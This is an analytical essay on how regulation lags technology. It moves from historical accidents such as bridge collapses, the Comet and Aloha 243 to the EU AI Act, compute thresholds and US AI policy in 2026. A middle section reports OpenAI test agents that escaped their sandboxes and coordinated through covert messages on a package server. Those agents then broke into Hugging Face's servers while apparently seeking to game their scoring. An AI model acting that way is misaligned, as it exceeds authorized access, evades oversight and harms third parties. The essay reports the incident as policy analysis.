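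Hansen and Tickner's evidence does not support their broad conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Four of the 88 complaints met their definition of a false alarm, but that share does not measure how many precautionary rules were unnecessary. Their strict definition also excludes false warnings that regulators rightly ignored, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Officials deciding whom to believe need to know how common such warnings are. The count could also change because a third of the cases are unsettled. If regulators had acted in all of those and half of the risks proved imaginary, it would rise from 4 to about 19.

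The swine flu case also shows that a false alarm can be a reasonable decision. In January 1976 a new strain resembling the 1918 virus made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died. As far as officials knew, every new strain had caused a major epidemic. The vaccine program would cost $135 million, and the 1957 pandemic had cost the country $7 billion. Counting only money, and assuming vaccination would prevent the whole loss, the program was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic like 1957's was above about 2%. The epidemic never came. About 40 million people got the vaccine, and it caused some deaths.

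Neither of the agency's volumes can show how often warnings are right. To find out, someone would have to track every serious warning issued in a given period, whatever happened next.

### How quickly technologies spread

Economists who study diffusion are less exposed to this problem because they choose technologies based on the available data rather than on whether they caused disasters. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies sooner after invention than older ones.

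Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. They put the average at 41 years, ranging from 117 years for mechanical spindles to 2 for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks. Their estimate of the trend is:

ln(lag) = 4.35 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

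The formula gives a lag of about 78 years for a technology invented in 1820, 32 years for one invented in 1900, and 10 or 11 years for one invented in 2000. The lag therefore halves with every 62 years that pass before a technology is invented.

The recent figures probably exaggerate the speed-up. The data end in 2023, so they leave out countries that will adopt 4G later, but they include all the slow adopters of the telegraph. The only technologies in the sample invented after 1990 are three generations of mobile network. Solar power took 56 years and electric cars 37, even though Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a 1973 prototype, long after the first ones were on the road. Still, the decline over two centuries is large, and these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

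When a technology took decades to spread, most countries could watch the pioneers' accidents and copy their rules. Faster diffusion removes that advantage. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that gaps between countries in the use of a technology closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. The pioneers never had anyone to watch, and most of the cases in the table took place in a pioneering country.

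These studies measure how fast technologies spread, and there seems to be no comparable study of regulatory delay. A researcher could start from the 31 technologies and look up the first warning and the first rule for each, which would avoid choosing cases by their outcome. For now, there is good evidence that diffusion has become faster, but not that regulation has become slower.

Even if the delay stays the same length, it can do more harm when a technology spreads faster. During a 16-year wait for a rule, use grows about threefold if it doubles every ten years, but 256-fold if it doubles every two. With the faster growth, far more people are exposed by the time the rule arrives, so the harm is greater unless the technology has become much safer.

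### Bridges that failed thirty years apart

Two British engineers, Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker, came close to proposing a law of technological failure. In 1977 they examined 143 structural accidents and noticed that major bridge failures had occurred roughly thirty years apart. The Dee Bridge in England fell in 1847, the Tay Bridge in Scotland in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State in 1940. In 1970 two steel box-girder bridges collapsed during construction. The collapse in Melbourne killed 35 people and the one at Milford Haven in Wales killed four, according to Firth's *Learning from history*.

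Brady explains in *The 30 year failure cycle* that Sibly and Walker thought the engineers had followed the accepted methods of their day. The methods failed because a factor that had hardly mattered in small bridges became decisive in large ones.

A steel strut gives a simple example. A short strut fails when the load crushes it, and the crushing load does not depend on its length. A long strut bows sideways first, at a load inversely proportional to the square of its length. Suppose a strut would be crushed at 100 tons and would bow at 400. A designer who checks only for crushing will get the right answer. If he doubles the length, the bowing load falls to 100 tons, and if he triples it, to about 44, but his calculation still gives 100. Every shorter strut he built successfully will have made him more confident in that calculation.

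At Tacoma Narrows, engineers neglected the force of the wind. In the 1850s John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, knew that wind could destroy a light suspension bridge, and he stiffened his decks with trusses and extra cables. His bridges were so steady that later engineers forgot the reason for the stiffening and gradually left it out. The Tacoma Narrows deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge, and was more than twice as long relative to its width. Several other suspension bridges had already begun to sway, but the designer went ahead. The deck collapsed in a wind of 42 miles per hour.

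Bridge designers had once understood the danger from wind but forgot it as their bridges succeeded, whereas the Comet's engineers had never known about the danger at their windows. Success had a similar effect on lenders before 2008, according to theories of neglected risk. In American Scientist (2004), the engineer Henry Petroski quotes a historian's account that the government inspector of the Dee Bridge disliked its design but approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working.

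The mechanism is convincing, but the thirty-year cycle is much less so. Sibly and Walker picked the failures from 143 accidents, and in a list that long it is easy to find a few that are evenly spaced. If three failures fell at random between 1847 and 1970, the chance that every gap would be at least 28 years is only about one in 1,400, but that calculation is valid only if no other failures could have counted. According to Brady, Sibly and Walker offered the interval as a point for discussion and not as a serious observation.

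They also suggested that thirty years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next. The 1970 collapses don't fit this explanation well. Firth describes box girders as relatively new at the time, having developed rapidly in the 1960s, so there had hardly been time for one generation to lose touch with another. Petroski (1995), in *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures*, suggests instead that engineers pay least attention to past failures during long periods of great technological change.

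Petroski tested the cycle by predicting a new failure. The Geophysical Institute in Alaska reported his forecast that a major cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to its towers, would fail catastrophically around 2000. None did, but he then counted as failures two footbridges that had swayed alarmingly, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris in 1999 and London's Millennium Bridge in 2000. When a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that the date "might still be in the range". He later excluded that bridge because the cause was undersized connecting plates rather than a new kind of behavior. His prediction is hard to refute if both the type of bridge and the meaning of failure can change. Petroski expects the next test around 2030.

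The footbridges do support the mechanism. People push slightly sideways as they walk, at half the frequency of their footfalls, and designers had safely ignored this force. London's bridge was light and flexible enough for the force to move it. Once the deck began to sway, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it sway more. The owners closed the bridge after three days and reopened it in February 2002 with dampers. Crowds had made highway bridges sway sideways in Auckland in 1975 and San Francisco in 1987, but footbridge designers generally treated these events as anomalies.

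### Accidents that theory could not foresee

The sociologist John Downer thinks nobody is to blame for some failures. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), he calls a failure an "epistemic accident" if it happens because of a technical belief that was wrong but that people had good reasons to hold beforehand.

His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, the Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot section of its cabin skin over Hawaii in 1988. A flight attendant was swept out and died. Boeing had divided the skin into ten-inch panels with straps between them, so that a tear would open one panel like a flap and let the air out safely. The design could tolerate a crack up to 40 inches long. To test it, engineers drove 15-inch blades into a pressurized section, and the skin tore as they intended. They also pressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice its planned life, without producing a major crack.

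But the test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had flown short trips in salty air for years. Faulty bonding had let moisture get between its metal sheets and corrode them. Tiny cracks formed around a row of rivets, then suddenly joined into one long crack that the straps didn't stop.

More testing would not have eliminated this risk. A test cannot reproduce every condition, so engineers have to decide which ones matter using the same theory they want to check. If the theory is wrong about what matters, the test may be wrong in the same way.

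Downer contrasts these epistemic accidents with the "normal accidents" described by the sociologist Charles Perrow, in which several trivial faults combine by chance. A blocked filter, closed valves and a hidden warning light, for example, all contributed to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Investigators learn little from such an accident because the exact combination may never happen again. An epistemic accident is likely to recur until someone corrects the mistaken belief behind it, and engineers learn a great deal from it. Downer also expects epistemic accidents to be more common in highly innovative systems, where engineers are working beyond their experience.

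The best theoretical support for the pacing claim comes from *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer 2019), which attributes the safety of airliners partly to manufacturers' restraint. They kept to similar designs for decades, so the lessons of one crash still applied to the next aircraft.

Only some of the cases in the table involve hidden errors that can defeat careful testing. The Comet crashes do, since de Havilland's fatigue test misled competent engineers. Parts of the mortgage collapse may, because the available records contained no national fall in house prices. Macondo mostly does not, because most of the errors there were failures to use existing knowledge, although Downer's *Rational Accidents* includes deep-sea drilling platforms among the technologies prone to such hidden errors.

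People can also disagree about what it was reasonable to believe. The official investigation of the Aloha accident blamed the airline's maintenance. Downer suggests that the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident was partly epistemic, because the plant's flood defenses reflected the best seismology available when it was designed. He concedes that the science may have advanced before the tsunami struck. If so, ignorance explains the original defenses, but refusal or neglect may explain why nobody raised them later. Downer thinks that many accidents, perhaps most, result from avoidable organizational errors.

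### Four objections

The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), argues that the law copes with most technological change without new legislation. A court can apply the ordinary rules on contracts or negligence to a new machine. Problems arise mainly when a new technology needs a special rule, or makes an old rule unclear, too broad, too narrow or pointless.

The cases partly support her view. A judge found BP grossly negligent under existing law, and the dispute over swaps was partly about whether an old rule on futures applied to them. But courts mostly deal with harm after it has happened, and the threat of lawsuits did little to prevent boiler explosions.

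The historian David Edgerton argues in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that people exaggerate novelty because they study inventions instead of the technologies in everyday use, many of which are old. This is a fair criticism of Rogoff. At Macondo, the crew was struggling with cement and pressure readings, and BP fought the leak with several methods that dated from 1979. Banking crises are older still. But novelty did matter for the Comet and for gene splicing, and it can come from scale alone, as it did when more money than ever before depended on repackaged claims on ordinary mortgages.

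Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist, defended learning by trial and error. Thierer, an admirer at the Mercatus Center, quotes his argument that if people must know how everything will turn out before they act, "you cannot do anything at all". Wildavsky also thought that making new things harder to try would leave existing hazards in place. Jets are strong evidence for his view, and so are the steamboat crews and builders who made boilers safer before Congress took effective action.

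Trial and error works less well without the advantages aviation had, such as frequent small failures. Someone also has to pass the lesson on, which Transocean failed to do after its near-blowout in the North Sea. And experience is not always needed, since biologists paused their gene-splicing experiments without waiting for an accident, and their field flourished. Wildavsky could also be too confident that a danger was imaginary. He argued that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, but a federal research program reported in 1996 that it had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States.

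The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), question whether invention is accelerating. They calculate that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This weakens any argument that starts from ever-faster discovery, but it has less bearing on arguments about how inventions spread. Portfolio insurance did its harm 14 years after the formula behind it was published, once many funds had adopted it. If ideas in general are becoming harder to find, ideas about safety may be too, so slower invention would not necessarily let regulators catch up.

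### The claim that survives

The cases do not support a law that societies always learn more slowly than they invent. Societies sometimes adopt safeguards before any harm occurs, countries with the same technology respond at different speeds, and many of the longest delays happened after people knew what to do.

The cases do support a narrower claim, that once a technology is widespread and profitable, governments often wait for a disaster before imposing precautions that the evidence already justified. This is most likely when disasters are rare and someone other than the people at risk would pay to prevent them. Faster innovation makes the problem worse when it exposes more people during the same delay, or when designs are replaced before anyone has found their faults. A study that chose technologies without regard to how they turned out could still refute this claim by finding that credible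 warnings usually led to binding rules before a disaster.

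## Rules for AI and the incidents of 2026

Lawmakers began writing rules for AI before it had caused anything like a boiler explosion or a blowout. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. Negotiators then had to add to the Act because the Commission had not planned for the kind of AI that spread fastest. In the United States, Congress had passed no comprehensive law on advanced AI by early December 2026, although a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into another company's servers in July.

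### The EU AI Act

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. This approach does not suit a general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT. The same model can screen applicants, write software and answer medical questions, and its developer cannot know what each customer will do with it.

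Such models were already known in 2021. OpenAI had released GPT-3 the year before, and negotiators for the member states began discussing general-purpose systems that autumn. But the subject became central only after ChatGPT appeared, and the final text set separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
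| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text that covers general-purpose models |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce those duties |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for most high-risk uses, postponed from August 2026 |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, postponed from August 2027 |

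Developers of general-purpose models had binding duties two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. Rules for steamboat boilers and deepwater drilling took much longer, but AI also spread much faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

The high-risk duties, which the Commission had planned from the beginning, will start more than two years after the duties that negotiators added late. Companies needed technical standards to show that they complied, but European standards bodies did not finish them by the 2025 deadline. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were unfinished and partly because businesses had lobbied for a delay.

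Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, but the technology also keeps changing while officials gather evidence. By the report's count, the programming tasks that agents could reliably complete grew from under 10 minutes of human work to about half an hour in one year. By comparison, the EU needed more than three years to turn its proposal into law.

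### Counting the computing power used in training

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must test the models for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

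Engineers estimate the total with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens would take about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold.

A developer can make this model more capable without further training by letting it do more computing each time someone uses it. Producing one token takes roughly 2 × N operations, or 4 × 10¹¹ for this model, so a 500-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning, the answer takes about a hundred times as much computing and may be considerably better on a hard problem. The training total is still 9.6 × 10²⁴, so the model stays below the threshold.

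Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. The Act can deal with some of these, since its preamble counts later training and the computing used to generate training data toward the total. It does not count computing done when a model is used, which Bengio and colleagues credit with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

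The threshold still has advantages. A developer can calculate the number before training begins, when there is no model to test. The Commission can also change the threshold, or designate a model that falls below it. So the number is a reasonably good way to decide which models officials should examine first, but a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

American lawmakers have mostly copied the method but set a higher threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would instead cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. That test has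 the same gap, and it also misses a powerful model that a company has not yet sold.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a "sandbox", an isolated virtual computer, and most were supposed to have no contact with one another. They could get software packages from an internal server, so they would not need the internet. OpenAI had tested this arrangement and believed it would contain them. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, to measure what the models could do without them.

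The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The research model caused most of the damage.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on the package server. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behavior in late May.

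On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents that were using the package server to exchange messages and move through the network, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. A week later the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI removed the agents' access, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, before the leaders responsible for handling incidents understood that agents had been communicating.

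On July 8 agents found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. It had told law enforcement that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but it didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 another alarm led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and on July 20 they connected their agents with the attack. The company announced this on July 21. It had taken nine days to trace the intrusion to its own models, and eight weeks had passed since some of its employees first saw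 agents reach the internet.

OpenAI also let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

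OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. The agents could already produce the expected answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring system to check how they had found an answer. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about that system. OpenAI's version did not check how answers were found, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

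The outside researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that, apart from the removals they marked, it had taken out nothing important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's account of its own response, so the record of missed warnings comes from the company itself. That record is probably reliable in what it includes, since it embarrasses OpenAI, but nobody independent has confirmed that it is complete.

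OpenAI lacked some knowledge it needed, because the agents combined previously undiscovered software flaws and cooperated on a scale the company had not expected. But it already had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and it had not used that software on these tests. Measuring a model's full abilities is a reason to remove restrictions, but OpenAI could have done that and still monitored the tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because this version is newer than the one available at the time and OpenAI tested it on an attack it had already studied.

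The incident also illustrates the weakness of a threshold based on how much computing went into training, which doesn't reflect how a model is run afterward. OpenAI found that the agents behind the incident had used an "incredibly large amount of reasoning effort". It also found that adding the instructions and surrounding software from the public version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during this test.

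The damage was limited, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The company called the incident a "warning shot", which seems a better description than "disaster". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's competitors Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

### Speed of the responses

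The table counts days from July 11, when agents first broke into Hugging Face.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | July 16 | 5 |
| OpenAI links it to its own agents | July 20 | 9 |
| House members introduce two bills on advanced AI | July 23 | 12 |
| OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model | July 25 | 14 |
| Alabama's attorney general sends OpenAI a subpoena | week of August 24 | about 45 |
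| OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports | August 26 | 46 |
| Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | September 29 | 80 |
| Congress passes a binding rule | not by December 3 | more than 145 |

The agents took only three days to get from the internet to Hugging Face's servers. Neither legislators nor investigators could have acted in that time. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents and, according to The Decoder, acknowledges that a full one could take weeks or months. That would still be faster than the Comet inquiry, but precautions against a three-day attack have to be in place before it starts. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alarms to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

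The two House bills appeared two days after OpenAI's announcement, but one of them, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft written before the attack. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described that draft on June 4.

The other, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous systems, and would require companies to report incidents within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during "structured testing". The July attack began inside a test and mostly involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

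European law has a similar limit. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply when a developer puts a model on the European market, which OpenAI never did with the research model. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement. Both sets of lawmakers seem to have assumed that a model would become dangerous when the public got access to it.

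### American rules through December 2026

States acted before Congress. California passed SB 53 in 2025, followed by New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three mainly aim for transparency, requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company supported all three.

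Other states met resistance from Washington. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, was sponsoring a bill to require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House had written to the senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

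Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. After the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, mostly about giving notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC as saying the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

One good reason for a single national law is that a small company may struggle to follow every state's rules. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, by an industry group's count. But a national law that overrides state laws also removes their protections, and the states cannot step in if Congress later falls behind. The June draft in the House would have blocked state laws for three years. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption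 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws.

At the federal level, the Trump administration preferred voluntary promises. In June 2026 the president set up a voluntary system for officials to examine advanced models before release. On September 29 six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signers promised four layers of protection:

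1. controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an outside auditor
4. an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and makes sure the company fixes any problems

These promises address what went wrong in July better than the Kill Switch bill does, because they cover training as well as release. But the accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

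The companies met administration officials on December 3 and agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they meet those dates, the accord will have produced results faster than most laws do. But such commitments can remain voluntary, as the safety plans for offshore drilling did until the Macondo blowout.

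The FRONTIER Act would make some of these promises compulsory by requiring independent audits and incident reports. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". The power over internal use matters because the July attack came from a model in internal use.

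Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act or any comparable bill by early December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, began rewriting it so that stricter state laws would remain in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Any bill would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

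### Slow legislatures and premature rules

Amodei compares legislatures to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He argues that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act. He thought even the policies governments were beginning to adopt were at least a year behind.

His proposal resembles the rules for airliners. Outside experts would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Developers would also have to secure their models and promptly report incidents.

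Amodei's warning about loss of control looks more credible because he wrote it a month before the attack on Hugging Face. But his forecast assumes that recent progress will continue for another year or two, and such rules would affect the company he runs. Anthropic can afford outside testing more easily than a small competitor can. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that large companies could use safety concerns to obtain rules that protect them from competition. Amodei's computing threshold would have the same weakness as the EU's, though it would spare most small developers.

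He also concedes much of the argument against acting early. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law could have imposed useless requirements and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. He says that with a fixed list, rules that matter very little can take 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks are left off. Such mistakes are harder to fix in a law than in a company's policy, which the company can rewrite in weeks.

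The EU's experience supports him on this point. If the EU had passed the 2021 proposal within a year, it would have had a law designed for the wrong kind of AI when ChatGPT appeared. Because negotiators were still working on the law, they could add the missing rules. But that was luck, and because of the same slow process, the duties for high-risk AI will begin more than six years after the Commission proposed them.

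Others think existing law is enough, or nearly enough. Ferguson and Trump have said that the government will strictly enforce current laws against AI companies that behave badly, and the FTC is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Alabama's attorney general demanded documents from OpenAI without a new AI law. This fits Lyria Bennett Moses's argument that courts can apply ordinary rules to most new technologies.

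That argument is weaker for the July attack. Breaking into a company's servers is a crime, but criminal law usually depends on a person's intent, and no one at OpenAI intended this. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been no malicious intent. A civil lawsuit might succeed if OpenAI had been careless, but it would come after the damage. Members of both parties have proposed bills to make companies liable for hacking by their agents, which suggests they are not confident current law does so. Existing law also gives officials little power to make a company monitor its tests before something goes wrong.

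### What caused each delay

The original gap in the EU's AI Act was partly due to ignorance. General-purpose models existed in 2021, but few officials expected one to reach hundreds of millions of people so soon. The pace of AI did cause a problem here, because it changed what the law needed to cover while negotiators were writing it. The later postponement had more to do with slow standards bodies and political pressure.

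OpenAI's main problem was that it failed to use information it already had, since the people in charge did not connect the warnings of May and June. Transocean made a similar mistake before Macondo, but it had four months after its warning to correct it, while OpenAI had two weeks between the June alarm and the breach.

In the United States, politics explains most of the delay. Uncertainty about the risks was a reasonable excuse in 2023, when Senate Democrats formed a working group on AI. Three years later Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, said there was "a perception that we haven't done anything", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. By then lawmakers had detailed proposals and disagreed mainly about whether to override state laws and how much, if at all, to regulate AI.

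It is too early to blame Congress for failing to respond to the July attack in particular, since the Dodd-Frank Act came 22 months after AIG's rescue. But the White House cannot attribute its own decisions to the speed of AI. It opposed even Utah's modest reporting rules five months before the attack, and afterward it again chose voluntary promises over binding rules.

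## Whether AI that improves AI would widen the gap

AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and help design the next models. If this makes AI improve faster, a law that takes two years to pass will apply to a more capable technology than it otherwise would have. The size of the effect depends on two numbers. If a capability doubles every d months and a rule takes L months to come into force, then by that time the capability has grown by a factor of:

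2^(L/d)

If L is 24 months, slightly longer than Congress took to pass the Dodd-Frank Act after AIG's rescue, the capability grows about 11-fold with a doubling time of 7 months, 64-fold with 4 months and 4,096-fold with 2 months. Seven months is realistic for programming, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports growth in agents' task lengths that implies a doubling at least every seven or eight months.

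When progress becomes twice as fast, the doubling time d halves, and the growth during the delay is squared, from 11-fold to about 116-fold. To hold the growth to 11-fold, lawmakers would have to finish in about 14 months if the capability doubled every 4 months, and in about 7 months if it doubled every 2.

The formula measures capability, and an agent that can work on tasks 64 times as long will not necessarily do 64 times as much damage. Harm may barely change and then jump once agents can do some particular thing, such as break into a well-defended server. Safeguards can also improve in the meantime, as they did for jets. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines a "capability-control gap" between what AI systems can do and what institutions can do to restrain them. The paper points out that a widening gap doesn't by itself show that control is inadequate,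 because the safeguards may have had a margin to spare. Neither side of this gap has an agreed unit, which is also a problem for Homer-Dixon's ingenuity gap.

### Faster technology, same people

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the history of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

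If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts, events would take the same course in less time. But technology might speed up while people do not, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration. They compare this to a century of technological change that takes the usual hundred years, but with everyone awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. People would then have about a tenth of the usual time to understand each invention and agree on what to do about it. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the US government's discussions during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, later wrote that if the government had had to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

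Institutions also have fixed waiting periods. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the first Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one reason was a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. The rule explains at most about half of the delay, but better technology would not have shortened that part.

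MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while by their estimate the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. Once AI does about as much thinking as people do, research effort would grow far faster than before. This argument depends on AI being able to replace human researchers, and on nothing else holding up research. They accept that progress would speed up less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, than in mathematics or computer science.

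The historical cases suggest that a shortage of thinking time would matter most when engineers have to learn what went wrong with one version of a technology before building the next. More time would not have helped Congress, which had sixteen years to think between the Franklin Institute's report on boilers and the act of 1852. But the Comet's engineers needed months to find out why it broke up, and aircraft designers had 8 to 16 years between generations of jets to learn from the previous one. Anthropic, by contrast, finished training three new models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* OpenAI took about eight weeks after the first sign that its agents had reached the internet to discover that they had attacked Hugging Face. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes how this could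 get worse. If each model helps to build the next one sooner, developers have less time to check that each model is safe before it starts helping.

### When the loop feeds itself

AI that helps build better AI could speed up progress for a while and then run out of easy improvements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions under which progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power.

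They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a company finds a way to train an equally capable model with less computing. Suppose it rises by 1%. The improvement directly changes the rate of further discoveries by a%, since researchers can build on it but have also used up an easy idea. It also makes the company's models c% more capable, and every 1% of extra capability speeds up discovery by b%. Economists call a, b and c elasticities. The acceleration sustains itself if:

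a + b × c > 1

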